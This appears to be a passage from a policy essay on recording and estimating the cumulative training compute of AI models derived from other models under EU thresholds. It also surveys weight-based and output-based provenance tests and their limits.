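| 1 | A | Random weights | Pre-training | 6.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 2 | A | Not applicable | Generating private training data | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| 3 | A | Run 1 | Fine-tuning | 5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 4 | B | Run 3 | Further pre-training | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |

Anyone can use this information to work out A's two totals (7 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP), B's one-third threshold and the final model's cumulative total. The record should state the method and uncertainty for each run, and include a checksum of the weight file so that B can check that the record describes the checkpoint it received.

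EU law requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle, and the European Commission expects them to document how they estimated compute, what they assumed and how uncertain the result is. But providers only have to show the compute figures to the AI Office, and a developer that modifies a model only has to document its own changes, so nobody has to record a model's whole lineage.

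The larger gap is the exemption for open-source models, whose providers need not keep this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. An open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is the kind of model that another company might train further, past 10^25. The exemption could still cover everything except the two compute totals.

### How many models state their ancestry?

Hugging Face, which held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, lets uploaders name a base model in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the site's ancestry records as almost entirely an honour system. It cites an earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues, who found that more than 60 per cent of the models on the site documented no parent. Horwitz and colleagues had to inspect the largest family trees by hand to fill in missing entries,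 and Hugging Face once asked volunteers to help add them.

Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so 60 per cent overstates the omissions. A stated parent can also be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the Llama3-V project of 2024, which turned out to be largely a copy of another group's model. Counts of derivatives, such as the 151,448 for Qwen, presumably rely on the same declarations and miss models whose makers left the field blank.

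No study appears to have measured how many models state their training compute. The share is probably much lower than the share that name their parent model, because the metadata field for the parent holds only its name. Even well-known models can lack a compute figure. The earlier estimate for Kimi K2.5 had to use its predecessor's token count.

### Filling in a missing figure

B can estimate A's compute with either of two formulas that the Commission recommends. One is based on the model's size and its number of training tokens, and the other on the chip-hours A used. Both are easy to apply, but it is also easy to make mistakes with them.

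One example in the European Commission's annex is a language model that, according to its published description, took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders seldom know the true utilisation, and if it was 35 per cent, the total was about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 30 per cent less.

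The token formula has to count every pass over the training data. The developer of one model with 2.6 billion weights had only 61 billion tokens of text but made 164 passes over them, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. An estimate that counted the dataset only once would be 164 times too low.

When both are available, a compute estimate based on model size and token count can be checked against billed chip-hours. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4 million H100 hours at half the chip's peak speed. If the cloud provider billed 8 million hours, either the chips were idle much of the time or the token count is incomplete.

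Without a record of a model's compute, outsiders can sometimes estimate it from what the developer discloses, as with Cursor's models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Composer 2.5's size but lists the additional training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't use the token formula to calculate Cursor's share of the compute. But Cursor says the base model supplied 15 per cent of the total, so if training the base took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 3 × 10^24 ÷ 0.15, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Any percentage error in the estimate for the base produces the same percentage error in the total.

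Estimates of total compute also depend on how such percentages are worded. eWeek reported that a quarter of the compute behind the earlier Composer 2 came from its base. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the same Cursor executive said that the base accounted for a quarter of the pre-training. The total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if eWeek's wording is right, but if The Decoder's is right, that figure covers only pre-training and leaves out an unknown amount of reinforcement learning.

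A regulator could learn more than an outsider by asking other companies for their records. According to Moonshot's statement on Composer 2, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a reinforcement learning and inference platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI. Fireworks presumably has usage logs for at least part of the work.

### What the 30 per cent margin does

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating compute if the result is, in the provider's best judgement, within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. This range includes the 10^25 threshold, and the uncertainty also shifts the threshold above which B becomes a provider.

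| | True figure 30 per cent lower | As reported | True figure 30 per cent higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's compute | 6.3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 |
| A third of A's compute | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Total after B adds 2 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.37 × 10^25 |

For simplicity, the table treats all of A's compute as direct and B's own figure as exact. If B's estimate may also be off by 30 per cent, B's addition, reported as 22 per cent of A's compute, could be anywhere from 12 to 41 per cent. It would reach those extremes only if the two companies erred in opposite directions. If both overstate their chips' utilisation by the same proportion, the errors cancel in the one-third test but not in the total.

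A model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be above or below the threshold. Duties have to depend on the reported figure, because developers can't act on a true figure they don't know. A regulator with limited time should first check reports between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, where an honest error can make a model that is above the threshold appear to be below it.

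The error margin should also be smaller once training is finished. The Commission justifies the margin partly by the difficulty of estimating compute before training ends, but a developer that hands over a finished checkpoint has its logs. A statute could keep the 30 per cent margin for forecasts and set a smaller one, say 10 per cent, for a record passed on with the weights.

### Comparing the weights of two models

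A model's record can leave out a parent model, by mistake or on purpose. Researchers have developed tests to detect such omissions, and the most reliable ones compare the models' weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. There is no reason for similar units to be in the same positions in two models with separate starts, but they usually are when one model was trained further from the other. The test shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. It then calculates a p-value, the probability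 of a match at least this close if the models had separate starts.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 2 7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For these pairs, the two more powerful versions of the test gave p-values too small for the computer to represent. The test worked even for Llemma, which had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. That is 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own token count, which is above the European one-third threshold.

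Some weight-based tests cannot tell whether two models share a base or only belong to the same series. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open models in *Who Built This Model?*. Existing methods gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, but they often confused unrelated models with models of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues measured the overall magnitude of the weights in each layer and compared how it changed from the first layer to the last. This method separated same-series pairs from shared-base pairs perfectly. The distinction matters for counting because developers normally train the sizes in a series separately, in which case one model's compute should not be included in the other's total.

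The history of a merged model is harder to establish. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, so a program can sample weights at the same positions in each model and solve for the parents' proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the recipe as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 of three parents, and recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their method needs a list of candidate parents, and it returned misleading proportions when they gave it a model's grandparents without its true parent.

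Their general scanner reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so. It named the right parent for all 13 models they scored and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. With so few comparisons, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3 per cent, which would mean many false accusations if a regulator scanned thousands of models.

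### Comparing the answers of two models

Developers of closed models do not publish their weights, so an outsider can only compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The test also compares the suspect in this way with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, the test classifies it as a descendant of that parent.

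They ran the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the reported descents were real, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, picked at random, 55 per cent of the reported descents were real on one set of models and under 10 per cent on the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. Using more prompts caught more real descendants but raised more false alarms, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent.

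The tested models had at most 4 billion weights, so these error rates may not apply to models near a legal threshold. The test is accurate enough to justify a regulator questioning a company but not fining it, because 5 to 10 per cent of its positive results are wrong.

### What defeats the tests

A developer that wants to hide which model it started from can reorder the hidden units, which takes almost no effort and defeats the simplest weight test. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches the units of the two models by how they respond to text. This test lacks the mathematical guarantee behind the p-values, but it worked across different model designs and still detected descent after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

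*AttnDiff* (2026) reports that some weight-based tests can fail after structured pruning, which removes large parts of a model. Its own method, which uses patterns in the model's attention (how it relates each word to the others), still gave similarity scores of at least 0.98 on pruned models. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner had trouble with added layers, finding no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

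| What the second developer does | Does the original's compute count in the EU? | Can tests find the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders hidden units | Yes | Yes, with Zhu and colleagues' second test |
| Trains heavily | Yes | Yes in weights, at least up to 37.5 per cent more tokens; less reliably in outputs |
| Merges several models | Yes | Often, if the tester has the right candidates |
| Removes parts of the model | Yes | Some tests fail |
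| Adds layers | Yes | Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner fails |
| Distils it into a new model | No | Not from weights |

Weight-based tests do not detect distillation. This does little harm under the Commission's rules, but a law that counted the compute used to train a developer's own private teacher model would have to rely on that developer's records.

Nobody has tested detection on a model like Composer 2, where the second developer may have used three times as much compute as the base model's developer. Cursor has confirmed that it built Composer 2 on that base, so the model would be a good test of these methods if Cursor gave researchers access to the weights.

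Even when a test works, people may dispute its result. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between features of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis went offline. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. A regulator that relied on such tests would need to publish its method and its comparison figures beforehand.

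### Descent says little about compute

None of these tests measures how much training took place. Zhu and colleagues' test gave the same result, a p-value too small to represent, for Llemma, which trained on 750 billion extra tokens, and for Vicuna, an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2. The plain distance between two sets of weights does not measure it either, because earlier researchers found that this distance is sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues' method can distinguish versions of a model that trained on different amounts of data, which might help to rank them, but it does not give a number of operations.

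A merged model's training compute includes each parent's entire training run, whatever the proportions of the merge, so a parent that supplies 0.37 of the weights still counts in full.

A test of descent can help check the list of parents in a record. If B reports that it trained a model from scratch with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a test shows that the model descends from A's, the regulator knows that B left out a run and can look up A's figure. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method, which returns a set containing all of a model's true relatives at a chosen level of confidence. But if A published no figure, the regulator still has to find out how much compute A used.

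### Trade secrets and small developers

Developers can reasonably object that a compute record gives away trade secrets, because anyone who knows a model's size can use its training compute to estimate how many tokens it was trained on. If A's direct compute was 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the model has 100 billion weights, A trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. A breakdown by stage would also tell competitors how much compute A used for reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that sharing such information with regulators carries security risks.

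The objection is strong against publishing the full record but weaker against disclosing the two totals. For a closed model, A could give B the totals under a confidentiality agreement and give the detail only to the regulator. If A will not trust B even with the totals, A could file its record with the AI Office, and B could submit its own compute there and learn which duties apply. With an open release, anyone may become the next developer, so the totals have to be public. But A has already published the weights, and the amount of training data seems less sensitive than those.

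The other objection is the burden on small developers. A full itemised report justifying every activity would be a lot of work for a firm with three engineers, and Casper and colleagues list regulatory burden among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Adding one line to an existing record is much easier. A small firm that rents its chips can calculate the figure with one multiplication, using the hours on its invoice. A law could require full reports only from developers whose models are near a threshold, and nothing from those whose additions fall below the minimum.

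Better accounting tools would make a model's compute history easier to establish. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that large companies already log their compute by project, but that no generally accepted accounting standard exists. It suggests that cloud providers issue usage reports in a common format, so that small companies don't have to invent their own methods. In the EU, the burden on the original developer is also reduced because the Commission already expects providers below 10^25 FLOP to monitor their compute closely in case they cross the threshold.

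Compute history is harder to establish for older models because their developers may have lost the logs or closed down. For models released before August 2025, the European Commission allows gaps in the training data information if the provider discloses and justifies them. A law could treat compute the same way and accept an estimate with a wide stated range. For new models, A should have to disclose the compute figure when it releases the weights, since it has the logs and the EU's fallback rule puts no pressure on it to do so.
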